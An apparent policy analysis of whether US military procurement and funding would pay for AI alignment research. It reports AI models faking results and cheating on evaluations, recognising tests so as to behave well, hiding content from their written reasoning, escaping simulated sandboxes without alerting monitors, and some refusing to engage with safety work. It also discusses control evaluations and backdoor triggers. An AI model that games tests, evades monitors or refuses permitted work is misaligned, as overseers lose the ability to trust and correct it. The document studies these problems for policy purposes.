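The buyer would pay up to $75 million a year for the vendor's fix, which is really worth $25 million. Removing the misalignment would be worth another $50 million a year, but the buyer expects to net $75 million with or without it, so the buyer has no reason to pay. Using the agent happens to be the right decision here, but if the hidden risk were 2 percent, the agent would lose $25 million a year on average while the buyer still expected to gain $75 million.

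The buyer would correct the mistake very slowly through experience. An agent with a true annual risk of 1.5 percent has an 86 percent chance of getting through ten years without a serious failure, and one with an annual risk of 0.5 percent has a 95 percent chance. After ten years without a serious failure, the buyer would have learned very little about which agent it had bought.

A buyer that had read the alignment research might well suspect a hidden 1 percent. But it couldn't tell a vendor that had removed the misalignment from one that only claimed to have, and both could ask the same price. The vendor that had done the work would have spent money for nothing. So telling procurement officers about misalignment won't produce much research money unless they can also check for it.

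### How much misalignment tests reveal

Some misalignment is easy to see. CNAS recounts that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that it sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done things it hadn't, even though its written reasoning indicated that these statements were false. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A military buyer would notice a model that invents sources or fakes results, and would pay for one that does so less often. The skeptics' argument therefore applies only to misalignment that tests miss.

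Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness was an early warning that this category might be large. CNAS reports that scaling up reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind much recent progress, seems to make models much more aware of being evaluated. If so, the training that makes the models worth buying also causes the problem.

Models have since become part of the testing process. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and help with the infrastructure for the models' own evaluations. The institute points out that a misaligned model in that position could sabotage the tests, but does not say that this has happened.

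The newest findings concern monitoring, which matters to a buyer because it can catch problems that acceptance tests miss. One AI model often monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

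*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence to examine when the model can do that much without writing. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

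The institute also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer model from an unnamed developer, code-named DERWENT.

Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The researchers had asked for the behavior, so the results show what the models can do when told to, not how often they would do it unprompted. The trend is still bad for a buyer, because written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence about a model's intentions, and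 it's becoming less dependable just as the military wants to give models more to do.

### Writing misalignment into the requirements

The obvious reply is that the buyer writes the requirements. If tests for narrow reliability miss misalignment, officials can add tests for it, and vendors will have to pass those too.

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) sets out how. Apollo specializes in testing models for scheming, the hidden pursuit of misaligned goals. It sells these evaluations, so it would gain from its own proposal. CNAS also draws on Apollo when it says that misalignment poses problems beyond unreliability, citing *Keep AI Testing Defense-Worthy*, a January 2026 Lawfare article by Apollo's Matteo Pistillo, whom CNAS thanks for comments on its paper.

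Apollo's plan uses the Pentagon's existing testing system. Testers would look for behaviors such as disabling oversight, deliberately underperforming, sabotaging a task or lying about actions taken. They would also run control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would contain a misaligned model that the other tests had missed. Both kinds of test would begin under controlled conditions in developmental testing. They would be repeated in operational testing, first with unclassified information and limited permissions and then with higher stakes. A model that showed worrying behavior would go back a stage.

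The pass mark is the part of Apollo's proposal that affects money. Apollo wants agencies to decide in advance what results they expect, record them in the test plan and compare the model's results against them. Until new guidance arrives, agencies could write acceptable failure rates into the success metrics of "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. A vendor whose model schemed too often would then miss a contractual target, just as it would if the model misdirected too many shipments.

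Apollo presents this as an application of principles the Pentagon already accepts. It defines reliability as a model's tendency to behave as its developers or deployers intend, so a scheming model is unreliable by definition. That was a reasonable reading in October 2025, but NSPM-11 has since defined reliability as performing "as required" under given conditions, and a model that schemes only outside those conditions could meet that definition. Scheming tests now fit better under the memorandum's requirements for robustness and steerability. LawAI notes that Congress has also asked the Pentagon for a standard framework for assessing AI models, and officials could include scheming tests in it.

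Other proposals address what agencies should do after they buy an AI system. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside an agency can be functionally indistinguishable from a disloyal employee, and that the government should adapt the continuous evaluation and monitoring it already uses on staff. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that accuracy isn't enough and that agencies must be able to detect a trusted AI misusing its legitimate access.

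A bipartisan Senate bill would partly address this (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose "concerning" behavior by their models, including past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. They would have to report such behavior within seven days of finding it material, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would give the logistics buyer a better estimate of the hidden 1 percent. But the bill sets no standard for a model to pass, and a company that looked less hard for misalignment would have less to report.

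### Whether such a requirement could be tested

A government body has already run roughly the kind of test Apollo wants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with the safety work. An agency could put such a test in a contract, but if confirmed sabotage had been the only ground for failing this one, all four models would have passed and no vendor would have had to pay for more research. The models may have been fine, but Apollo concedes that a lack of evidence of scheming doesn't prove that a model isn't scheming.

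Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence from a passed test. Suppose a contract allows sabotage in at most 1 run out of 1,000. A model that sabotaged exactly that often would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without sabotage, so 3,000 clean runs would give the buyer 95 percent confidence that the model met the limit. Automated testing makes that many runs practical. But if the model recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does, only 600 of the runs are evidence about its behavior in use. At the same confidence level, 600 clean runs rule out only sabotage rates above about 1 in 200. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean runs provides evidence about its behavior in use.

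More realistic tests would help. CNAS recommends building evaluation environments that closely imitate national security systems, like the cyber ranges where the military practices computer attacks and defense. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo suggests developing decoys for use in real defense deployments, where a model would have less reason to suspect a test. Defense lags behind in evaluation research. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, CSIS reports that studies benchmarking language models in a large preprint repository rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defense. Most of those were about text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

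A pass mark also gives vendors a reason to train for the test. CNAS warns that if the government penalizes models whose written reasoning shows misalignment, developers may train them to leave such reasoning out, which hides the problem. The same could happen with Apollo's acceptable failure rates if vendors know the tests well enough to train on them. CNAS therefore wants the government to support several independent evaluators, since developers have conflicts of interest and one evaluator may catch what another misses. That would also create more customers for companies like Apollo.

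Control evaluations avoid part of this difficulty because a human red team can play the misaligned model, so the tester doesn't need the real model to reveal its intentions. They're probably the easiest of Apollo's proposals to turn into an acceptance test. But a vendor can pass by improving its monitors and access limits, without researching the model's objectives.

A procurement requirement would bring money into interpretability only if it called for evidence from inside the model. The required test could resemble Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5, in which testers suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether it still behaves. In May 2026, Apollo argued for similar reasons that evaluators need deeper access to models' internals. A vendor that had to supply such evidence would have to pay for better methods if the existing ones weren't good enough. The Orange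 Book, the Pentagon's 1980s standard for secure computers, was an earlier attempt to demand evidence about how a product was built.

In the logistics example, suppose a new test reveals half of the hidden 1 percent. The buyer now sees a risk of 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and will pay up to $25 million a year to remove the newly revealed half. It will still pay nothing to remove the other half. If the vendor merely trains the agent to pass the new test, the visible risk drops back to 0.5 percent while the true risk stays at 1.5 percent, and the buyer may pay that $25 million for nothing. The requirement is therefore only as useful as the test behind it, and a contract for a logistics agent is unlikely to pay for inventing a better test. A research budget would probably have to fund that work.

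## The objection that military money would bend the research

Even if the Pentagon paid for better tests of misalignment out of a research budget, some critics would object that the money would change what researchers study and whom the results serve. They have several different worries, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others. Military funding may draw civilian scientists into weapons work. The vocabulary of AI safety may weaken the older discipline of safety engineering. Research presented as safety work may mostly make models more capable. A model that a commander can control may be no safer for anyone else.

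### A small DARPA project

These worries came up in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, after Mike Vaiana of AE Studio announced AICRAFT, a project that DARPA funds and AE Studio runs. The premise is that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, so AE Studio lends them its engineers. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers, who would each receive $1,000 and spend about four hours over two weeks guiding the work. The engineers would spend at least 60 hours testing each idea in a pilot, and the most promising pilot might continue for three more months.

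The six pilots, at 60 hours each, total 360 hours, or nine weeks' work for one full-time engineer, which is too little to change a field's direction. But AE Studio presented the project as DARPA's first direct engagement with alignment researchers, and hoped its success would lead to government funding on a scale that philanthropy can't match. The critics were mostly reacting to that prospect.

AE Studio evaluates the proposals itself. When asked for its criteria, Vaiana was reluctant to give specifics because AE Studio wanted many kinds of ideas, especially ones that would otherwise go untested. Researchers therefore have a lot of freedom during the two-week pilots. But AE Studio recommends pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension, so researchers who want one have a reason to consider what DARPA would like. Vaiana later announced a government-funded program with almost the same format,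 but its applicants must address one of six open questions. That call is narrower than AICRAFT's, though AE Studio describes the questions as its own and may have had ordinary reasons for focusing the work.

AE Studio has other sources of money. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit it founded, lists the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among the funders of its research. A group with several funders can more easily turn down a project that one of them wants.

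### Whether basic research stays clear of weapons

Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist and former staff writer at Quanta Magazine, made the strongest criticism in the discussion. Rorvig argued that militaries are about the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, and that the purpose of aligning military AI is to make it as dangerous as possible. The announcement reminded Rorvig of a petrochemical company visiting an environmental conference to recruit help with cleaner extraction.

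Vaiana replied that AICRAFT falls under budget category 6.1, basic research, and compared it to a National Science Foundation grant. DARPA also funds more applied research, but AICRAFT isn't part of it. Vaiana wrote that Rorvig's conclusion therefore wouldn't follow unless all basic research on alignment should stop.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) used the Pentagon's own calls for proposals to examine how much the label "basic" separates a project from military aims. They began with 46,175 solicitations from the federal grants database, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Keeping only those from the Department of Defense left 9,292, and keeping only PDF files left 7,187. They made this collection searchable, grouped calls that agencies had reissued under nearly identical titles, and sorted passages into 40 topics with a statistical model before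 choosing documents to read closely.

They found military purposes throughout the calls for basic research. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" work and quotes the Pentagon's definition of basic research as work with no specific application in mind. It also requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs." An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, gives field artillery targeting as a possible use.

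The fellowship's neuroscience topic also changed. In 2016 it included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later calls, the interfaces were meant to connect troops with AI systems, and brain research had become a source of ideas for AI.

But the influence runs in both directions, which is why the researchers call it "mutual enlistment." New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent in universities. Officials were slow to accept deep learning, the basis of today's AI models. In calls from 2017 and 2018, they complained of its "crippling fragility," and in several they ruled it out. By 2021, officials were predicting in one call that autonomous systems would soon carry out many cyber tasks, though they acknowledged that deep learning came with few guarantees about behavior.

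Widder and colleagues see a recurring device here that they call "one small problem." Officials praise a technique, point out a weakness and ask researchers to fix it, so each round of funding justifies another. A supporter of defense funding could cite the same documents as evidence that a buyer who finds a weakness in a technology will pay for work on it, as supporters predict. The two sides disagree mainly about whether scientists should help the Pentagon, and less about what it does.

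The study covers only what the Pentagon asked for, so it can't show which proposals won or what the winners then did. It describes its analysis as indicative and doesn't compare the military calls with civilian ones. Its findings undermine Vaiana's reply as moral reassurance, because they show that a funder can have a military use in mind for category 6.1 research. They don't show that the money changed anyone's results.

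Some evidence for that comes from earlier research they cite, which two of them co-wrote. It found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to a culture of benchmarks affected the course of language-processing research. The same could happen in alignment, where a funder who wanted scores would favor problems that can be scored.

Refusing military money is easier for some researchers than for others. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense, according to Widder and colleagues. Military money partly supports the work of Widder's co-author Sireesh Gururaja, though not this study, and he still co-wrote a severe critique of such funding. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, build on the study and urge AI researchers to turn down even basic research money from the military when they can. They acknowledge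 that people early in their careers have less choice. They suggest that those who can't avoid the money scrutinize how their work serves military agendas and look for collective ways to sabotage those agendas.

AE Studio doesn't claim that its work is far removed from military use. In its post *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, it welcomes DARPA's larger program as a step toward getting alignment research into government and military applications.

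### New meanings for old safety terms

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a different criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the terms of safety engineering and changed their meanings, which they call "safety revisionism." Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, and they think militaries should hold AI to stricter standards than AI companies propose.

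| Term | Meaning in safety or security engineering | Meaning they criticize in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets | Keeping a model in line with human intentions, or limiting the spread of its capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in a defined setting | A basis for setting targets, or an argument that a model won't cause a "catastrophe" |
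| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

The difference matters because an engineer's safety case depends on a threshold that somebody has already set. One common scale has four levels, ranging from a safety function that may fail once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed to one that may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists estimate the risk and public institutions decide how much to accept.

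A company that promises its model won't "undermine" safety measures has given no number to check, but an official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the product has met a military standard. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI, relied on general capability tests instead of established safety methods and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

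In this argument, AI research harms the military, so it isn't really an example of military money bending research. But it does give a reason to worry about what the money buys. If a program office paid for an alignment evaluation and skipped the ordinary analysis of how a system might hurt people, the military would end up with less safety than before. Apollo Research's testing plan raises this danger because it defines reliability broadly, which is the kind of redefinition that Khlaaf and Myers West dislike. But it also offers a way to avoid the danger, because it would add scheming tests to the Pentagon's existing ones instead of replacing them.

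Khlaaf and Myers West offer little evidence that the language of alignment has already led anyone to deploy an unsafe system. Their main examples of inadequate testing are Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, and they don't trace the use of those systems to that language.

They also treat claims about a model's intentions as speculative, which was easier to do in April 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness suggests that traditional thresholds are vulnerable too, because a model that recognizes a test could meet a threshold that it would miss in use. An agency therefore needs both a threshold for its evidence to meet and alignment research to tell whether that evidence is reliable.

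### Safety research that makes models more capable

At its peak, the space race took 4.4 percent of the US federal budget. One forum essay on AI safety explains that the US spent this much because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon is similar to landing one on a Soviet city. The engineers could tell themselves that they were working on exploration. The essay suggests that interpretability researchers similarly believe they are making AI safe, while companies can also use the ability to see inside their models to find inefficiencies and build stronger ones.

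The essay's example is Hyena, a language model design whose computation does not grow with the square of the text's length, as it does in the standard design. Hyena's designers said that tests from interpretability research had helped guide their work. The essay advises researchers to ask who will actually cite their results, since almost anyone can imagine a good use for them.

Hyena shows that the transfer can happen, but not how often it does or how much the interpretability tests contributed. The space program is also a mixed precedent. A commenter on the essay added that satellites had military value too, but that spacesuits and life-support systems turned out to have almost none. Alignment methods probably vary as much in military value, so the analogy supports examining each project but only weakly supports rejecting interpretability as a whole.

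The essay is mainly about commercial pressure, which exists with or without Pentagon funding. Military money would reduce that pressure if it supported work with no commercial use, and would add to it if defense officials also chose projects for their effect on performance. AE Studio emphasizes performance in its own pitch, arguing that as models keep learning after deployment, only alignment that also makes them more capable will last, because further improvement would strip out any other kind. But a funder who took this as a rule would reject a method that halved a model's deceptive behavior without improving its performance, and companies have the least reason to pay for that kind of work.

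AICRAFT had no such rule. Its applicants had to propose a testable idea in AI control, alignment or interpretability and say what they would look for after two weeks. A larger program with a military customer waiting for the results might be stricter.

### Who gets to control the model

Even a model with no hidden objectives can be dangerous to people other than its operator, and NSPM-11 is explicit about who the operator should be. The White House rule bars vendors from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a fielded system. It mentions government approval, but as written the approval may apply only to modifications, in which case a vendor couldn't keep an off switch at all. Under the looser version in the White House fact sheet, a vendor could also disable or degrade a system with prior approval.

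The rule has some safety benefits. It stops a vendor from quietly updating a model after the military has tested it, which would make the test results out of date. It also means that an enemy who broke into the vendor would not find an off switch to use during a battle. But by taking away the vendor's power over its customer, the rule also removes a safeguard against misalignment. If the vendor found out after delivery that its model contained a hidden trigger like the one in the sleeper-agent experiment, the people who know the model best would have to persuade an agency to accept a repair or a shutdown, perhaps during an operation that depends on the model.

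It also affects what happens when a working model is given a bad order. NSPM-11 does set limits. It defines the chain of command as the people through whom authority is exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective," forbids using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech, and holds commanders responsible for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service."

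In their commentary, Nguyen and Horowitz are more sympathetic to the memorandum but see a related gap. Nguyen thinks the rule settles who controls a deployed system, which was one of the questions in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. Nguyen wants Congress to decide. Horowitz adds that accountability through a chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and doubts that everyone will trust this White House to do so.

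This matters for research because methods of control can serve different people. One method might let whoever operates a model change its objectives easily, while another might hold the model to certain limits even when its operator wants them removed. The first kind fits NSPM-11's definition of steerability and DARPA's AI Forge program, whose website, hosted by GovSignals, includes the question of whether "we" can keep "effective authority over agents" as mission objectives change.

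Some critics of military AI want the second kind. Tech Policy Press' *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* asks whether companies could design language models that refuse to become tools of war, or that stay within national and international law. NSPM-11 doesn't say whether a refusal trained into a model before delivery would count as preventing the model's use. A researcher who wanted to make such refusals hard to remove would probably struggle to get Pentagon money. The memorandum does leave a little room for this work, because its instruction to prioritize research on steerability and controllability ties that research to mission requirements, "including constitutional protections."

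Rorvig made a similar point in the AICRAFT discussion, arguing that alignment with a military isn't enough and that AI also needs firm moral principles, such as peace and lawful behavior. Another commenter replied that this was a wish, not a technical proposal. That reply is too quick, because companies already train models to refuse harmful requests, and spelling out which orders are lawful is a specification problem, although a very hard one.

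Still, commanders share many interests with everyone else. A model that deceives its commander also endangers civilians, so they would benefit from research that prevented such deception. Military funding looks most defensible for this work, but it is a poor source of money for research on preventing abuse by the people in command.

### Whether refusing the money would help

The best reply to Rorvig in the discussion came from a commenter who argued that the military will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers take part, so a boycott would leave those systems with whatever alignment the remaining people could manage. The commenter thought researchers should ask whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely, and stop worrying about their own moral purity.

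The earlier logistics example shows when this reply works. If the military is already using the agent, research that cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 4 percent to 1 percent makes everyone who might be harmed safer. But a cautious military would not have used the agent at 4 percent and would start using it at 1 percent. The military then benefits, while people who live near the supply depot face a new risk and get none of the savings.

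The reply is therefore strongest when the military is impatient, as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy and Central Command's wartime use of Claude show it is now. How much an individual researcher's refusal matters also depends on how easily the military could find someone equally good to take the contract, and neither side in the discussion offered evidence about that.

These calculations cover only accidents. Estimates of failure rates cannot settle the disagreement with pacifists, who consider a targeting system part of the harm even when it works exactly as ordered. In their view, making it more reliable may make things worse.

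### Public money in a field that can't easily check its progress

Some alignment researchers distrust government money of any kind, and one has argued on LessWrong that no funding would be better than public funding. The researcher contrasts alignment with cancer research, where clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients, even if much of the field's work is wasted. Alignment has no comparable test. If a government put $100 billion a year into it, people whose projects were alignment research in name only might soon make up more than 90 percent of the field. They would review the papers, train the newcomers and advise politicians on whom to fund, and good researchers would have trouble finding one another.

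Other researchers replied that the problem comes from spending large sums on hard questions, whoever pays. One said that private funders of AI safety often rely on superficial signs too. Another pointed to France, where many secure, publicly funded posts seem to have helped the country excel in pure mathematics. But mathematicians can judge a result by checking its proof, while the mathematics in an alignment paper may be valid and still have nothing to do with how real models behave.

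DARPA is a better funder than the one in this argument, because its program managers are closer to the research than politicians would be, and AICRAFT gives people who work on alignment the first choice of projects. AICRAFT also funds only six short pilots, which is far too little money to flood the field. A more realistic danger is that a military funder would push researchers toward whatever they can demonstrate. The critic of public funding accepts that interpretability and other experimental work can get good feedback, but fears that a field focused on such work would neglect the most dangerous problems, which give no warning. Defense officials who need results to show Congress would probably make this neglect worse. They would do the least harm, and perhaps the most good, by funding better ways to detect hidden misalignment, which would give the field some of the feedback it lacks.

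## Whether the Pentagon spends on what its policy asks for

The U.S. government orders research and pays for it in separate steps. The president can tell agencies what to prioritize. Congress passes an authorization act each year that sets defense policy and spending limits, and then a separate appropriations act that provides the money. An office can therefore be legally required to test AI systems without getting new money to do it. Supporters of defense funding can cite many recent orders from the White House and Congress, but much less evidence from the budget.

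### What the White House ordered

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, is the clearest statement of demand. In it, the White House tells agencies to prioritize research and development on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not specify how much to spend. A clause at the end makes the whole memorandum subject to the availability of appropriations. An agency could comply by giving this research higher priority or by relabeling work it already funds.

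The other relevant orders have deadlines, counted from June 5:

| Order | Due | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for computing resources, which should include an AI test range | September 3, 2026 | The range depends on appropriations |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | October 3, 2026 | White House officials review it before publication |
| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3, 2026 | The same, and the methods may be classified |
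| Procurement changes to bring in the newest models faster | October 3, 2026 | None of its own |

The test range could be especially useful to alignment researchers, who need realistic settings that a model is less likely to recognize as tests. But the memorandum calls only for a roadmap that "should include" one, so agencies could meet the deadline without building anything.

As of early December 2026, outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies delivered the strategy and the test methods on time, because both go to White House officials first and the public may never see the methods. That secrecy also weakens their effect on research, because contractors with security clearances can work toward a classified standard, but a university group that might invent a better test can't read it.

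More is public about a program created by a different executive order, issued on June 2. The order lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily for government review before release. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency had a key role in this testing by late August, though its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The program gives the government some of the access that a serious test of misalignment would need. But a developer that dislikes the results can stop submitting models, while a vendor that withdraws from an acceptance test loses the sale.

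Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives as a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off approach and attributes the change partly to evidence of models getting around limits set by their programmers. The testing orders support this interpretation. But agencies had the same 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models as to write the methods for testing them, so the faster purchasing could easily begin before a standard test exists.

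The Pentagon's own AI strategy, from January 2026, is less cautious. It accepts imperfect alignment in order to move faster, and none of its seven "pace-setting projects" is mainly about assurance. The projects include drone swarms, AI agents for planning operations and a chatbot for the whole workforce.

A buyer can accept imperfect alignment and still pay to improve it. In the logistics example, a buyer already running the agent at a 4 percent risk had more to gain from alignment research than one still waiting to deploy it. By this reasoning, the Pentagon would deploy quickly and fund alignment research at the same time, but the January strategy commits it only to deploying quickly.

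### What Congress has ordered

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, has several provisions on advanced AI. Apollo Research reviewed the text that passed the House and picked out seven provisions that it thought would do most for AI security. Four of them relate most directly to alignment.

Section 224 is the only one of the four about research. It allows the secretary to set up National Security and Defense AI Institutes at host institutions, where researchers would work on the foundational science of military AI and build test beds for evaluating systems before deployment. Apollo hopes the institutes would study threats from misaligned behavior. But the section doesn't require the secretary to create them, and one with other priorities could choose not to.

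Section 1533 requires a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer to develop a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses, and guidelines for models it is considering. This could matter more than the institutes if the team included tests for misalignment, because every vendor would have to deal with those tests. But as Apollo describes the section, a framework that covered only accuracy, speed and resistance to hacking would also appear to satisfy it.

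Section 1535 comes closest to the concerns of researchers who fear a takeover by AI. It creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must identify ways to preserve human decision-making and assess whether people could override such systems. This suggests that the military cares about more than narrow reliability. But the committee is to produce a policy and a strategy, and somebody else would have to fund any research it called for.

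Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, including ways to measure "trustworthiness". Section 6601 directs the NSA to look for weaknesses in advanced AI systems, with a focus on theft and sabotage by foreign states. As in Rosenblatt and Berg's argument, foreign sabotage gets into law more easily than misalignment that no enemy caused.

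Work on the fiscal 2027 act shows the same interest in control. The House passed its version 216–212 in July 2026, authorizing $1.15 trillion, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its draft in June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the committee wants from autonomous weapons and military AI:

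- operators who can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- compliance with the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy

The requirement to record a system's logic could create demand for interpretability, since a neural network's written explanation of a decision may not match the process that produced the decision. But if testers accept the written explanation, a vendor can meet the requirement just by logging it.

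The committee would also create a repository of incidents, including unintended behavior and near misses. This would help in the logistics example, where the buyer could learn very little from ten years without a serious failure about whether its agent's yearly risk was 1.5 percent or 0.5 percent. If near misses were 50 times as common as serious failures, the buyer would expect about 7.5 of them in ten years from the worse agent and 2.5 from the better one, and it could tell the two apart sooner by pooling records from several offices. But a model that hid its misbehavior well would leave few near misses to record.

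Both chambers are also pushing adoption. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft has a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The Senate bill orders a department-wide ecosystem for deploying AI agents, MeriTalk reported. It would also create a four-star command for drones. A committee staffer quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) hoped the command would help the services "integrate and go fast", and another said it would get some authority over testing. A command whose main job is to field drones quickly has less reason than an independent tester to look for rare faults.

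The frontier model bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 would require more disclosure. Besides reporting worrying behavior by their models, large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of those weights or another national security incident. According to Vincent, the bill would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress regulates the whole industry.

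The companies would bear most of the cost of reporting, but the bill's guidance for contractors would be voluntary. In October, four months after NSPM-11 and ten months after the 2026 act, Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", so at least one of the bill's sponsors did not think those measures had solved the problem.

### Where the money goes

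The Pentagon's budget has no single line for AI assurance and testing. When officials presented the fiscal 2026 request in June 2025, they gave autonomy its own section for the first time, but that section had no category for testing and assurance. Its $13.4 billion included about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater vehicles, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software and other work that served all of them.

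The closest thing to a budget line for AI testing is in the July 2025 budget reconciliation law. It gave $124 million for AI capabilities to the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. That money could pay for testing AI or for using AI to test other equipment.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier AI companies are larger. It signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for access to their models and help in using them.

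| Item | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All military research, development and testing | House bill, fiscal 2027 | $221 billion | House Appropriations Committee Democrats |
| Autonomy and autonomous systems | Request, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Pentagon budget briefing, June 2025 |
| Four frontier-model contracts | 2025 | Up to $800 million in total | Vincent |
| AI capabilities at the Test Resource Management Center | 2025 | $124 million, once | Reconciliation law |
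| Research on NSPM-11's four properties | 2026 | No amount given | White House |

The $124 million is less than 1 percent of the request for autonomy and less than the ceiling of any one of the four contracts. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and one is only a request.

It may also leave out most of the testing. A program office usually pays for tests out of its own budget, so some of the $9.4 billion for aircraft will go to testing their software. DARPA's AI Forge funds research on control and interpretability from another account, and intelligence agencies don't publish their programs in detail. One percent of the autonomy request would be $134 million a year, an amount that could easily be included in larger budget lines without being listed separately. These figures show that officials haven't made assurance a visible priority with a budget that Congress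 can track, but they don't show that the Pentagon spends little on it. A separate budget line for assurance would be the best evidence of lasting demand.

The clearest evidence against the supporters is the budget of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Senate committee wants this office to ensure that autonomous systems work "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader.

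The Pentagon requested about 50 percent more for research, development and testing as a whole than Congress provided for 2026, but two-thirds less for its independent testers, so a general squeeze on the research and testing budget can't explain this cut. The House bill provides $221 billion for that budget, $75.1 billion more than Congress provided for 2026 and $2.2 billion more than the Pentagon requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The testing office tests far more than AI, and Hegseth presented the 2025 cut as a way to remove duplication, so this isn't a decision about alignment. But it reduces the staff who could tell a program office that its AI isn't ready, which also reduces the pressure on vendors to fund research.

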